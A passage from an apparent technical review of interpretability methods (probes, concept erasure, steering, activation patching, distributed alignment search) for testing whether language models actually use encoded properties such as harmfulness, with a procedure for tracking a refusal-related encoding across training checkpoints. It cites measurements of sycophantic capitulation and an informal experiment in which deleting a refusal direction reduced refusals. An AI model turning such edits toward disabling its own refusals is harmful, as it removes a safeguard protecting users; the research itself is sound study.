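*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't guarantee an AUC of 0.5. Suppose every harmless prompt scores 0, while 90% of harmful prompts score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both averages are 0, but the AUC is 0.9 because a random harmful prompt outscores a random harmless one 90% of the time. A researcher checking an erasure should therefore report the refitted probe's held-out loss along with its AUC.

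A later layer may also rebuild the property from other parts of the activation or from other token positions. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. To prevent this, *LEACE* proposes "concept scrubbing", which erases the property at every layer in order. The researcher fits the first layer's eraser, runs the erased activations through the next layer, and fits that layer's eraser on the result. Fitting all the erasers on the unmodified model could miss information, because each erasure changes the activations that later layers receive.

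Scrubbing part of speech from Pythia-6.9B raised its prediction loss from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte, while scrubbing random subspaces of the same size raised it only to 0.66. This is strong evidence that the model relies on the erased subspace. But predicting from token frequencies, without context, gives a loss of 2.66. Losing part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model worse than that, so some of the increase probably came from giving later layers activations unlike any that occurred in training.

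*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compares leading erasure methods and finds that all of them trade off completeness (removing the whole property) against selectivity (removing nothing else).

### Jiang's test on models trained to track a state

Jiang asked how often single-direction ablation fails in trained models. The main experiments use four-layer networks with 128-dimensional activations and three tasks:

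- **Parity:** say whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- **Permutations:** combine a series of reorderings of three objects and give the current arrangement, one of six.
- **Bracket depth:** say how many brackets are currently open, from 0 to 10.

For each task, Jiang trained transformers, two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens. Jiang trained each of the 15 combinations of task and architecture with four random seeds, for a total of 60 runs.

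Jiang deleted one probe direction from the activations and then refitted the probe. In 58 of the 60 runs, its accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the original. The other two runs were both Mamba on parity, and accuracy changed substantially in only one of them. A probe for a task with several classes has several weight vectors, and deleting all of them didn't prevent recovery either.

Jiang then deleted whole subspaces found by INLP, up to 100 directions in the small models. The relative loss below is the accuracy lost divided by the original accuracy above chance. If a parity model falls from 98% to 62%, with chance at 50%, the relative loss is 36/48, or 0.75. The last four rows are for pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on the same tasks. These models have 768-dimensional activations, and Jiang deleted up to 256 directions. All figures are averages over four runs.

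| Model and task | Directions deleted | Refitted probe accuracy (chance) | Relative loss | Loss with random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, parity | 96 | 0.656 (0.5) | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Small Mamba, parity | 72 | 0.512 (0.5) | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Small transformer, permutations | 96 | 0.194 (0.167) | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Small transformer, depth | 100 | 0.314 (0.091) | 0.932 | 0.586 |
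| Pythia-160M, parity | 140 | 0.538 (0.5) | 0.713 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 255 | 0.635 (0.5) | 0.886 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-160M, depth | 256 | 0.420 (0.091) | 0.918 | 0.418 |
| Mamba-130M, depth | 256 | 0.492 (0.091) | 0.713 | 0.103 |

On parity and permutations, erasing the subspace lowered performance by 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten small-model combinations, while erasing random subspaces lowered it by at most 0.039. Jiang reports that deleting a single direction had lowered performance on these tasks by at most 4.9%. An appendix comparison shows larger single-direction losses on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the difference between erasing the subspace and deleting one direction may be smaller than the main text suggests. The refitting result doesn't depend on those figures.

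Bracket depth is harder to judge, because INLP deleted 100 of the 128 dimensions without reducing the probe to chance, and deleting that many at random is already destructive. The small transformer lost 0.829 when only 32 directions were deleted, compared with 0.038 for a random subspace. Those 32 directions clearly matter to the model, although a refitted probe could still read depth without them.

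The pretrained results have similar limitations. Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance before the limit of 256 directions, so Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds on those that complete erasure would cause. The losses also vary widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

The large losses on parity and permutations are not very surprising, because the probed property is the answer the model has to give and the erased layer was nearly always the last of the four. Little follows that layer except a normalization step and an output layer. The output layer is a linear classifier, so it can't do much once the answer is no longer linearly readable. These results show that the erasure works, but they give little evidence about whether a model uses a property that isn't its answer. The selectivity control from amnesic probing wouldn't help here, because it gives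 the label back to the model, which would solve the task outright.

In one Mamba run on parity, erasing 23 directions from the last layer left a refitted probe at 0.514, practically chance, yet the model still solved the task. The information may have survived in nonlinear form. For example, the activations for "odd" and "even" could have the same average but different lengths. Normalization divides each activation by its length, so any component that was equal in both classes becomes smaller in the longer one, and the output layer can read that difference. Whatever the explanation, this run shows that a successful linear erasure with no effect on the task doesn't prove the model has stopped using the property.

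Jiang also found that the layer where a probe works best isn't always the layer where deletion does the most damage. For bracket depth in Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate at the last layer, where deleting its direction did 0.7% damage. Four layers earlier, the same kind of deletion did 46% damage. Researchers who ablate only at the best probe layer could easily conclude that the model doesn't use the property.

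### When bracket depth is a by-product

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* also studies bracket depth, with apparently the opposite result. Its small two-layer transformers learned to predict the next token in balanced bracket sequences with 20 to 40 bracket types. Accuracy was how often they chose the right closing bracket when the matching opener was at least ten positions back. In the models trained on harder versions of the task, deleting the direction of a depth probe had no effect on accuracy. Blocking the second layer's attention from each closing position to the matching opener lowered it by 0.967, while blocking a random attention link lowered it by 0.014.

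The difference comes mostly from what the models were trained to do. Jiang trained networks to output depth, while the next-token models have to predict which type of bracket closes next. Depth doesn't determine the type, since "([" and "[(" both have depth 2 but need different closing brackets. Depth can therefore be readable in a next-token model without helping it predict the type.

Depth may still affect outputs that the accuracy measure does not cover. In the training data, a sequence can end only when no brackets are open, and at the maximum depth the next token must be a closing bracket. A good next-token predictor should therefore distinguish depth zero and the maximum depth from the rest. Measuring the probability of ending the sequence would test for this effect more directly than checking the type of closing bracket.

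The study also tested distance, which is how far apart two tokens are in the nested structure. Deleting the eight directions that best captured distance lowered accuracy by 0.015, compared with 0.485 for eight random directions. The output layer evidently relied on the distance directions less than on typical ones. But the study doesn't report refitting a probe after either the depth or the distance deletion, so the information may have survived.

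The location of the deletion also matters. The probes were fitted on the final block's activations, after the second layer's attention had already found the matching opener. If the deletion happened there too, it couldn't show whether attention had used depth or distance earlier. The study concludes from a follow-up test that attention likely does use the decoded geometry. Removing the probe-aligned directions from the vectors that determine attention reduced the share of attention on the correct opener by 0.78 to 0.89, though the study gives no random-subspace figure for that test. "Decodable but unused" is therefore too strong a description of these models. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the output layer doesn't need the deleted directions to choose a closing bracket.

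Another result from the same study supports Jiang's warning. A probe on the final activations identified the type of the most recent unclosed bracket with 100% accuracy. The model needs that information to close the bracket correctly, but deleting the probe's direction did far less damage than blocking the attention link.

Blocking a link can also miss a second route. In a subject-verb agreement version of the experiment, blocking the second layer's link from the verb to its subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four models. The fourth model also sent information through the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked the link in both layers.

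### Weak and unstable directions

Deletion also fails if the estimated direction is poor. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, looked for a direction that distinguishes cases where a language model abandons a correct answer after a user objects. They estimated it from the average difference between activations when the model gave in and when it held firm on the same question. They then deleted it at every layer in three models and measured how often the models switched to a wrong answer:

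| Model | AUC of direction | Change in switching (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts causal relevance, but three models are weak evidence for a general rule. The interval for the smallest model also includes the effect found in Qwen2.5-7B, so the two effects may not differ. Their caution about probe quality is still sound, because each direction was estimated from between 61 and 84 questions, and deleting a badly estimated direction leaves most of the true one in place.

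If a probe has an AUC of 0.63 at an early checkpoint and 0.95 at a later one, deleting its direction may have a larger effect at the later one just because the direction is better estimated, even if the model relied on the property equally at both.

The fitting method can also change the result. A difference of class averages includes anything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, such as length or formality. Logistic regression gives less weight to noisy components, so it can produce a different direction from the same data. In an informal experiment on open models, deleting the logistic direction for refusal in Gemma-2 reduced refusals, while deleting the difference of averages slightly increased them. For sycophancy in Llama-3, only deleting the difference of averages reduced the behavior. In both cases, both directions had detected the behavior well and had steered it when added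 or subtracted. When the two methods disagree, a null result from one shouldn't count as evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

### What to run at each checkpoint

**The probe and the deletion have to act at exactly the same point in the network.** A Mamba block returns its new output and the running residual stream separately, so reading the stream without adding the new output gives the activation from one block too early. In Jiang's models, the resulting error was 31% of the activation's size in the middle layers and over 90% at either end. For Pythia, a common software library returns the last layer's activations after normalization, while an intervention on the block changes them before normalization. If the probe used standardized activations, its weights also have to be divided by the standard deviations to give a direction in the original space.

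The erasure test should be run separately on two subspaces. Erasing the subspace fitted to the current checkpoint's activations tests whether the model depends on the property as it is encoded now, and erasing the one from the reference checkpoint tests whether it still depends on the old encoding. If the encoding has drifted, deleting the old subspace may have no effect while deleting the new one stops the refusals. The frozen eraser should keep its old directions but use the current checkpoint's average activation. Otherwise, if training has shifted all activations uniformly, the eraser will move every activation by an arbitrary amount.

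After the erasure, the researcher should train a new probe to confirm that the property has been removed. This probe needs prompts that the eraser hasn't seen. LEACE makes the class averages exactly equal on the prompts used to fit it, so a probe trained on those prompts will fail even if the erasure doesn't generalize. The researcher should refit at the erased layer and at later ones, in case the model rebuilds the property. A small nonlinear probe is a useful extra check. A refitted probe may well succeed after the frozen erasure, which means only that the current encoding extends beyond the old subspace.

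Each erasure needs to be compared with deleting several random subspaces of the same dimension, and that dimension should be the same at every checkpoint. If INLP needs 10 directions at step 1,000 and 60 at step 50,000, the later deletion may do more damage just because it is larger. Plotting the loss against the number of deleted directions, with the random curve beside it, makes this visible. For a two-class property, LEACE always removes one dimension, which makes matching easy. Where possible, the random deletions should also remove a similar amount of variance, because deleting a direction along which activations barely vary can be harmless regardless of what it encodes.

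Every run should measure the output in the same way, with the same prompts, decoding method and numerical precision. Aamir and Bin Adil found that switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed about one in ten of their outcome labels, enough to hide an effect of five percentage points. For harmfulness, the researcher should record the probability of refusal as well as whether the model refuses.

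## Changing the information to test whether the model responds to it

A deletion test measures damage, which can have many causes. Changing the information allows a more specific prediction. If a model relies on its encoding of harmfulness, changing the encoded value for a harmless request to that of a harmful one should make the model refuse, and the reverse change should make it answer a harmful request.

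### Steering

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + *βv*

Here *v* is a vector of length one, often a probe's direction, and *β* sets how much of it is added. If refusals rise as *β* rises, the model responds to *v*. That doesn't prove that its ordinary refusals depend on the property *v* detects.

In the two-number network, the output is *y* = 3*a*, which ignores harmfulness, *b*. A probe fitted on noisy data might still have the direction (0.1, 0.995), because the word "bomb" helps to predict harm. A push of 20 along this direction adds 2 to *a* and therefore 6 to *y*, twice what the word "bomb" adds. A researcher would see refusals rise after pushing along a direction that predicts harmfulness very well, even though the network never uses harmfulness.

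Steering can also fail when the model does use the information. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained on both images and text use image-related directions when they reason about text alone. In Chameleon-7B, removing one such direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on a text navigation task by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on Boolean logic by 5.6. But adding the same multiple of that direction to every token did not reliably improve navigation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the useful signal is in how the projection onto the direction varies from token to token, and adding a constant amount leaves those differences unchanged.

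### Patching and interchange interventions

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input, so the researcher doesn't have to choose how much to change it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. The researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation in place of the component's own. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

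Patching a whole activation transfers everything in it. Suppose the base prompt asks how to build a birdhouse and the source prompt asks how to build a bomb. After a whole-activation swap, the model may refuse because it now represents a request about bombs. An interchange intervention on a single direction replaces only the component along *v*:

*h*′ = *h*(base) + [*v* · *h*(source) − *v* · *h*(base)] *v*

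If *v* encodes only harmfulness, the model should refuse to help with the birdhouse after the swap. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. The test set should include pairs with the same harmfulness, where the swap should change nothing. Without these pairs, a direction that merely triggers refusals could score well.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, describe distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that some of them had introduced a year earlier. DAS looks for the subspace to swap instead of taking it from a probe:

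1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, and start from a random subspace.
2. Swap that subspace between pairs of inputs and run the rest of the model.
3. Compare the output with the one the source's value should produce.
4. Adjust the subspace by gradient descent to reduce the error, leaving the model's weights fixed.
5. Test the final subspace on new pairs.

Because DAS selects a direction by how well swaps along it succeed, it can find one that produces the right output through a mechanism the model never uses on its own.

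### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues explain how this happens. Take an activation with two coordinates. The first is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and the second is always 0. The output equals the second coordinate, so it is always 0 and can't depend on harmfulness. Now swap along *v* = (1, 1)/√2, from the harmless source (−1, 0) into the harmful base (1, 0). The component along *v* changes from 1/√2 to −1/√2, a difference of −√2, so

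*h*′ = (1, 0) − √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1)

The output moves from 0 to −1. The opposite swap gives (0, 1) and an output of 1. After a swap, the output matches the source's harmfulness perfectly, so DAS would count *v* as a success.

This direction combines a "disconnected" coordinate, which tracks the property but has no effect on the output, with a "dormant" one, which could affect the output but never varies. Swapping along the direction uses variation in the disconnected coordinate to give the dormant one a value it never normally takes. Swapping either coordinate alone has no effect, and neither does swapping the whole activation, which is the warning sign to look for. Deletion is no safer, because removing *v* from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5) and changes the output to −0.5.

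Training could create this situation. Suppose an early checkpoint wrote harmfulness into both coordinates, and its probe had the direction (1, 1)/√2. Later training stops writing harmfulness into the second coordinate but leaves the output rule unchanged. The frozen probe still has an AUC of 1, and swapping along its direction still changes the output, even though the model no longer uses harmfulness. A refitted probe reads only the first coordinate, and swapping that coordinate has no effect, which is the correct result.

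Makelov and colleagues found a likely real case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John hands milk to someone, the model correctly names Mary as the recipient. The researchers swapped activations between sentences that list the two names in opposite orders, to try to make the model choose the wrong name. They ran DAS on the residual stream and on the hidden activation of an MLP, a part of the layer that processes each token separately. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

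| Swapped part | Preference for the right name removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A figure above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. The MLP direction had a large effect even though swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Many disconnected directions are available in the MLP because its hidden activation has 3,072 dimensions but its output to the residual stream has only 768. At least 2,304 dimensions therefore have no effect on that output. Makelov and colleagues consider swaps in the residual stream, where most of the probes in checkpoint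 studies operate, less prone to the problem.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They regard a direction that flips 4.2% of answers as the result of a failed search, since their own experiments have reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components may each supply part of a signal, so one of them can matter without flipping many answers. Reporting both measures, along with the whole-activation swap, makes it unnecessary to choose between these views.

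Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine direction look false. They use a three-unit network in which an input *x* gives *h* = (*x*, 0, *x*) and the output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. The third unit carries the signal, and replacing its value at input 1 with its value at input 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. After removing the disconnected part of the unit's direction, they get only 1.8. But the removal shortens the vector, and their formula requires a vector of length one. Rescaling the remaining direction to (0, 2, 1)/√5 gives 5, so the genuine direction passes. The direction that Makelov and colleagues built as an illusion, (1, 1, 0)/√2, leaves the same rescaled direction, so it also passes. This network therefore can't show whether the test works.

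They are still right that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine direction can have a large disconnected part. Swapping the whole activation is the better first check because it doesn't depend on how one divides a direction.

### A subspace at right angles to the probe

In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) compared a probe with a subspace found by search, using questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" At layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, their probe predicted the day of the year with an R² of 0.981, where 1 is perfect. Deleting the probe's directions lowered accuracy on the duration questions by 0.6 percentage points. Deleting a four-dimensional subspace that they attribute to distributed alignment search (DAS) lowered it from 42% to zero. Deleting random subspaces of the same size lowered it by 0.04 points on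 average. They report the same contrast in three other models with up to 9 billion parameters.

The average angle between the probe's directions and the damaging subspace was about 88°. Two random four-dimensional subspaces in a space of 2,304 dimensions are separated by an average angle of arccos √(4/2304), or 87.6°, so the probe overlaps the damaging subspace no more than a random subspace would. Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the probe reads a direction the model doesn't compute with.

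That conclusion depends on what the search found, and the search didn't use swaps. It deleted a subspace on every pass and adjusted that subspace according to the loss on the correct answer. The main text says the search minimized this loss and the supplement says it maximized it, but only maximizing it fits the collapse in accuracy. So the search looked for the subspace whose deletion would raise the loss most, which doesn't have to be one that encodes dates.

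The deletion seems to have removed more than the dates. Afterward, none of the model's answers began with a whole number, although a model that had lost only the dates could still guess one. The loss on the correct answer rose by about 69, while guessing evenly among the model's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of only about 12.5. The deleted component was 19% as long as the activation, compared with 4% for a random subspace, so the random controls changed the activation much less. The features best aligned with the subspace at that layer respond to "is" and other forms of "to be". On duration questions worded differently, the deletion only halved accuracy, from 17.5% to 8.5%.

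Deleting the subspace doesn't stop the model from answering questions in general, though. Scores didn't change on 80 addition questions and 80 counting questions, and fell 10 points on 80 questions about removing items. The subspace may carry dates or durations, or something else the model needs before it can answer a duration question with a number. A swap could distinguish these possibilities. If the subspace carries the dates, replacing its values with those from a question with different dates should change the model's answer to that question's duration. Fadnavis and colleagues report no such swap within a single model.

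They also followed Pythia-1.4B through training. The date probe's R² was 0.956 before training and 0.998 at the end. They report that the deletion effect emerged only as training proceeded, but give no deletion figures for individual checkpoints. They chose the layer separately at each checkpoint, and their choices ranged from layer 3 to layer 23. An untrained model also can't answer duration questions, so no deletion could lower its accuracy. The initial probe score is solid evidence that dates can be decoded without training, but the timing of the causal effect is much less certain.

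### Regularized probes that line up with DAS

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found much closer agreement between probes and a DAS direction trained on swaps. They gave Llama-2-7B prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" for 8,000 people, where the next digit gives the decade of birth. They swapped the component along one direction between two people's activations at the last token of the name, then measured how far the predicted decade was from the source person's.

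| Direction | Probe error | Error after swap | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularized probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Regularized probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

Making no swap also gives an error of 13.7, so swapping along the unregularized probe's direction had no useful effect. The regularized probe predicted birth years less accurately, but its direction worked almost as well as the one DAS found. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the unregularized probe's direction was 89.8° from the DAS direction, and the regularized probe's was 28.9° from it.

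The explanation lies in how regression sets its weights. Emneby and colleagues divide the activations into principal components, which are directions that vary independently in the data. For *n* prompts and a ridge penalty *λ*, the weight on each component is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + *λ*/*n*)

Suppose one component has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the target. Another has variance 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.0001 that is pure sampling noise. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 1. With *λ*/*n* = 0.01, the weights are 0.495 and 0.0099. The unregularized probe still predicts well because the noisy component barely varies, but the probe's direction lies mostly along that component, which the model may not use.

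Testing on held-out data doesn't always catch this. It did for Llama, where the unregularized probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new people. In the small transformer, the unregularized probe's held-out error was about a tenth of the regularized probe's, yet steering with it had almost no effect. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by the result of the intervention. They used causal data in this small way to select their regularized probes, but fitted every candidate only to predict the target. For Llama, too strong a penalty turned the probe away from the DAS direction again.

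These swaps might be activating a dormant pathway. Emneby and colleagues argue that the risk is limited because they copy only values that occur naturally, but copying a natural value can still produce an unnatural activation. In the two-coordinate example, the value along *v* came from a real prompt, but the resulting activation, (0, −1), never occurs. The regularized probe provides better evidence against a dormant pathway. A dormant direction doesn't vary with birth year, so its covariance with birth year is about zero and a regularized probe gives it almost no weight. Swapping along that probe's direction still roughly halved the error, which a dormant pathway can't easily explain.

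### Why the two studies disagree

The most likely reason is that the searches had different objectives. Emneby and colleagues looked for a direction that transfers the property, while Fadnavis and colleagues looked for one that disrupts the model's answer.

Regularization may also contribute. Fadnavis and colleagues also used ridge regression but didn't tune the penalty on interventions. Their four-dimensional probe captured 3% of the activation's length, less than the 4% for a random subspace. Emneby and colleagues' unregularized probes likewise pointed in directions with little variance.

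But a stronger penalty probably wouldn't remove the whole disagreement. As the penalty grows, a ridge probe turns toward the direction of greatest covariance with the target. Mean projection, which deletes the differences between class averages, uses directions of that kind. Fadnavis and colleagues found that those directions were still 87° from their damaging subspace. Deleting them caused an 18.5-point loss, so date-related directions may matter more than the 0.6-point result suggests. However, deleting the four highest-variance directions caused the same loss, so it may have little to do with dates.

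The inputs also differed. Fadnavis and colleagues fitted their probe on prompts about single dates and ran their search on questions about the difference between two dates, whereas Llama only had to report the decade of the birth year the probe predicted. Running a swap-trained search on the duration questions, with probes fitted to the same questions at a range of penalties, would help separate these explanations.

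### Decodable, but with no selective handle

A probe can locate information in directions that also serve other purposes. Zhang and colleagues also studied BAGEL, a model with separate routes for generating images and understanding them. For each route, they took the direction from the average image activation to the average text activation and halved every activation's projection on it in layers 21 to 27. Halving the projection on the generation direction hurt spatial tasks by 16.8 percentage points more than symbolic tasks. Doing the same for the understanding direction hurt symbolic tasks by 10.9 points more than spatial tasks, but this difference was not statistically significant, even though a probe reading only that direction reached an accuracy of 0.73.

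They then deleted larger subspaces, with up to 32 dimensions, from the understanding route, but none was selective. Deleting 16 dimensions lowered performance by 32.3 points on symbolic tasks and 19.7 on spatial ones. After they removed the generation direction, amplifying this 16-dimensional subspace recovered 6.9 points on spatial tasks and 5.1 on symbolic ones.

The model clearly uses something in that subspace, but these interventions can't separate spatial information from whatever else is there. It is therefore fair to say that they found "no selective handle", which is a weaker claim than saying the spatial information is "unused". The choice of contrast may also be part of the problem, since a direction that distinguishes text from images may not be the one that carries spatial relations.

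### What to hold constant across checkpoints

A steering vector of fixed length becomes weaker relative to the activations as they grow. If a typical activation has length 20 at step 1,000 and 100 at step 50,000, a steering vector of length 10 is half as long as the activation at the first checkpoint and a tenth as long at the second. The researcher should set the vector's length to a fixed fraction of the typical activation length at each checkpoint, and plot the results for several fractions.

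A dose set relative to the activations' length can still mislead if a few directions account for most of that length. In Emneby and colleagues' Llama activations, the largest component had a variance of 25,570 (a standard deviation of about 160), while the regularized probe's direction had a variance of 3.83 (a standard deviation of about 2). A push of 16, a tenth of the largest component's standard deviation, would be about eight standard deviations along the probe's direction, far beyond anything a normal prompt produces. It therefore helps to also report the dose in units of the gap between the harmful and harmless averages. In interchange interventions, the swapped activations determine the dose, but the gap between the averages can also change during training.

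As with erasure, the number of dimensions should stay fixed, and random controls should change the activation by as much as the real intervention does. Zhang and colleagues used such controls in Chameleon-7B. Removing their direction lowered performance on the spatial task by 15.2 points more than on the symbolic task, while removing random directions that took away as much of the activation gave an average difference of −1.9 points. Researchers who choose a dose by its effect should check it on a separate set of prompts. Zhang and colleagues used 125 examples to choose the dose and another 125 to check it.

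Every checkpoint should also get the same base and source prompts. Studies often keep only the pairs that a model answers correctly, but the set of such pairs changes as the model learns. One remedy is to report results on all pairs and, separately, on those that every checkpoint answers correctly. A checkpoint that almost never refuses can't show many refusals after a swap, however strongly it relies on harmfulness. The whole-activation swap gives a rough idea of how large an effect is possible at that layer and position.

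Finally, the researcher should search for a new subspace at each checkpoint and test the frozen one beside it. Zhang and colleagues applied Chameleon-7B's direction to LLaMA-7B, a text-only model with a matching architecture. Navigation accuracy fell by 2.0 points, compared with 27.2 in Chameleon-7B, and they infer that multimodal training introduced the dependence. But LLaMA-7B might use similar information in a different direction, which this test would miss. In the larger Chameleon-30B, they first found no effect in 19 combinations of layers and doses. After they re-estimated the direction from real images in full sequences, removing it hurt the spatial task by 33.2 points more than the symbolic one.

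Each fresh search needs the same amount of training, several random starts, and held-out pairs. In Fadnavis and colleagues' experiments, repeated searches for a four-dimensional subspace in one model found subspaces 12° to 34° apart. For six dimensions, the largest angle between two subspaces averaged 87.7°, perhaps because the extra dimensions were arbitrary. A difference between two checkpoints' subspaces counts as movement only if it exceeds the difference between repeated searches at one checkpoint. A search with shuffled source labels is also a useful control because it shows how well DAS can do on held-out pairs when there is no property to find.

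## Telling the cases apart: a procedure and a worked example

Probes, erasures and swaps each leave something undecided, so a diagnosis needs all of them, run on the same prompts at the same layer and token position (a "site", for short). For harmfulness, take a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, and count the model as correct when it refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one. Then collect six results at each checkpoint:

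1. Behaviour: the share of prompts the unmodified model handles correctly.
2. Frozen score: the AUC of the probe from the reference checkpoint.
3. Refitted score: the AUC of a probe fitted to the current checkpoint.
4. Cost of erasing the old subspace, the one fitted at the reference checkpoint, in percentage points of behaviour.
5. Cost of erasing the new subspace, the one fitted at the current checkpoint.
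6. Swap response: how often exchanging the new subspace's component between a harmful and a harmless prompt changes the reply to match the source.

The researcher needs to compare each drop in score after an erasure with the drop from erasing a random subspace, and to train a new probe after each erasure. They measure behaviour first because it limits what the other tests can show. A model that answers everything scores 50%, and no erasure can lower that by much. At such a checkpoint, the researcher has to measure the probability of refusal instead, or run the relearning test.

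The table assumes that the behaviour is still intact.

| Frozen score | Refitted score | Erasing old subspace | Erasing new subspace | Swap | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Costly | Costly | Changes replies | Unchanged and still used |
| Low | High | No extra cost | Costly | Changes replies | Moved, still used |
| Low | High | Costly | Costly | Changes replies | Partly moved, or the old subspace now carries something else the model needs |
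| High or low | High | No extra cost | No extra cost | No effect | Readable, not needed at this site |
| High or low | High | Either | Costly | No effect | The erasure probably does damage for another reason |
| Low | Low | Uninformative | Uninformative | Uninformative | No longer linearly readable at this site |

"No extra cost" means no more than a random subspace costs.

### An invented series

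The numbers below are invented. The frozen probe comes from an earlier reference checkpoint, and deleting a random subspace lowers performance by 1 point at every checkpoint.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 90% | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Frozen AUC | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Refitted AUC | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Cost of erasing old subspace | 30 | 1 | 1 | not run |
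| Cost of erasing new subspace | 30 | 29 | 1 | not run |
| New probe after erasing new subspace | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | not run |
| Replies changed by swap | 62% | 60% | 2% | not run |

At A, nothing has changed. Each of the two erasures lowers behavioural accuracy from 90% to 60%, and 29 of those 30 points are specific to the erased subspace. The remaining 60% is above the 50% expected from guessing, so the model also uses some information outside that subspace.

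At B, the encoding has moved and the model has moved with it. The frozen score alone would have suggested a loss of information.

At C, both probe scores are the same as at B, but the model no longer depends on what the refitted probe reads. It still handles 90% of prompts correctly, so it must have some way to distinguish the requests it should refuse, perhaps by reading harmfulness at another layer or token position, or by using cues such as the topic. The diagnosis is "readable, not needed at this site". The closest real case is the Mamba parity run in which Jiang's erasure left a new probe at chance without hurting performance.

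At D, no linear probe recovers much information about whether a prompt is harmful. The model's replies still separate harmful from harmless prompts 89% of the time, so the model hasn't lost the distinction. It must encode the information at other sites, or at the probed site in a form that a linear probe can't detect. If the accuracy of the replies had also fallen to 50%, forgetting would be a more plausible explanation.

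If the new probe at C had scored 0.93 after the erasure instead of 0.51, the test would be void. With normally distributed scores, a fall from 0.94 to 0.93 leaves about 95% of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts, while a fall to 0.51 leaves less than 2%. With 95% left, the erasure's 1-point effect on the model's behavior could mean that the model didn't need harmfulness, or that it depended on harmfulness completely but read another copy of it. C would have no diagnosis until the researcher erased more thoroughly and ran the model again. Nearly all of Jiang's single-direction deletions failed this way. A score of 0.70 would also leave the test inconclusive, because about a third of the separation would remain, which may be plenty for the model.

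### The old direction still moves the output

Training can make a model stop encoding harmfulness along the old direction while its later layers still respond to that direction. Harmful and harmless prompts then have the same value along it, so the frozen probe performs at chance. But adding a large vector along the old direction still produces refusals, so a researcher who only tested steering would wrongly conclude that the model still uses the old encoding.

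Swapping natural values corrects this, because copying a value that is the same in both prompts changes nothing. If steering along a direction has an effect but swapping does not, later layers can use the direction but earlier layers don't encode the feature along it. In the two-weight model, this is the state with *e* = 0 and *a* large, from which further training could restore the encoding quickly. Even a swap can give a misleading result if the direction activates a dormant pathway, so the whole-activation swap should be run too.

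Ravulapalli and Chadha show that a model's response to a push at one site can differ greatly from what it does unaided. At step 8,000, Pythia-1.4B answered 298 of 400 questions wrongly when unaided. A push toward the right answer corrected 239 of these errors, a push toward the answer the probe decoded corrected 56, and a random push corrected 12. Later layers could already act on the right signal at that site.

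### The model reads the property somewhere else

Pattern C can appear at a fixed site because the model now makes its decision at an earlier layer. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, replaced activations from harmful requests with activations from matched requests without the harmful content. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered a refusal measure by 0.12, 0.11 and 0.20 at layers 8, 12 and 14, but by only 0.014 at layer 16. The model had apparently made its decision before layer 16. In OLMo-3-7B, the same replacement at layer 16 lowered the measure by 0.62.

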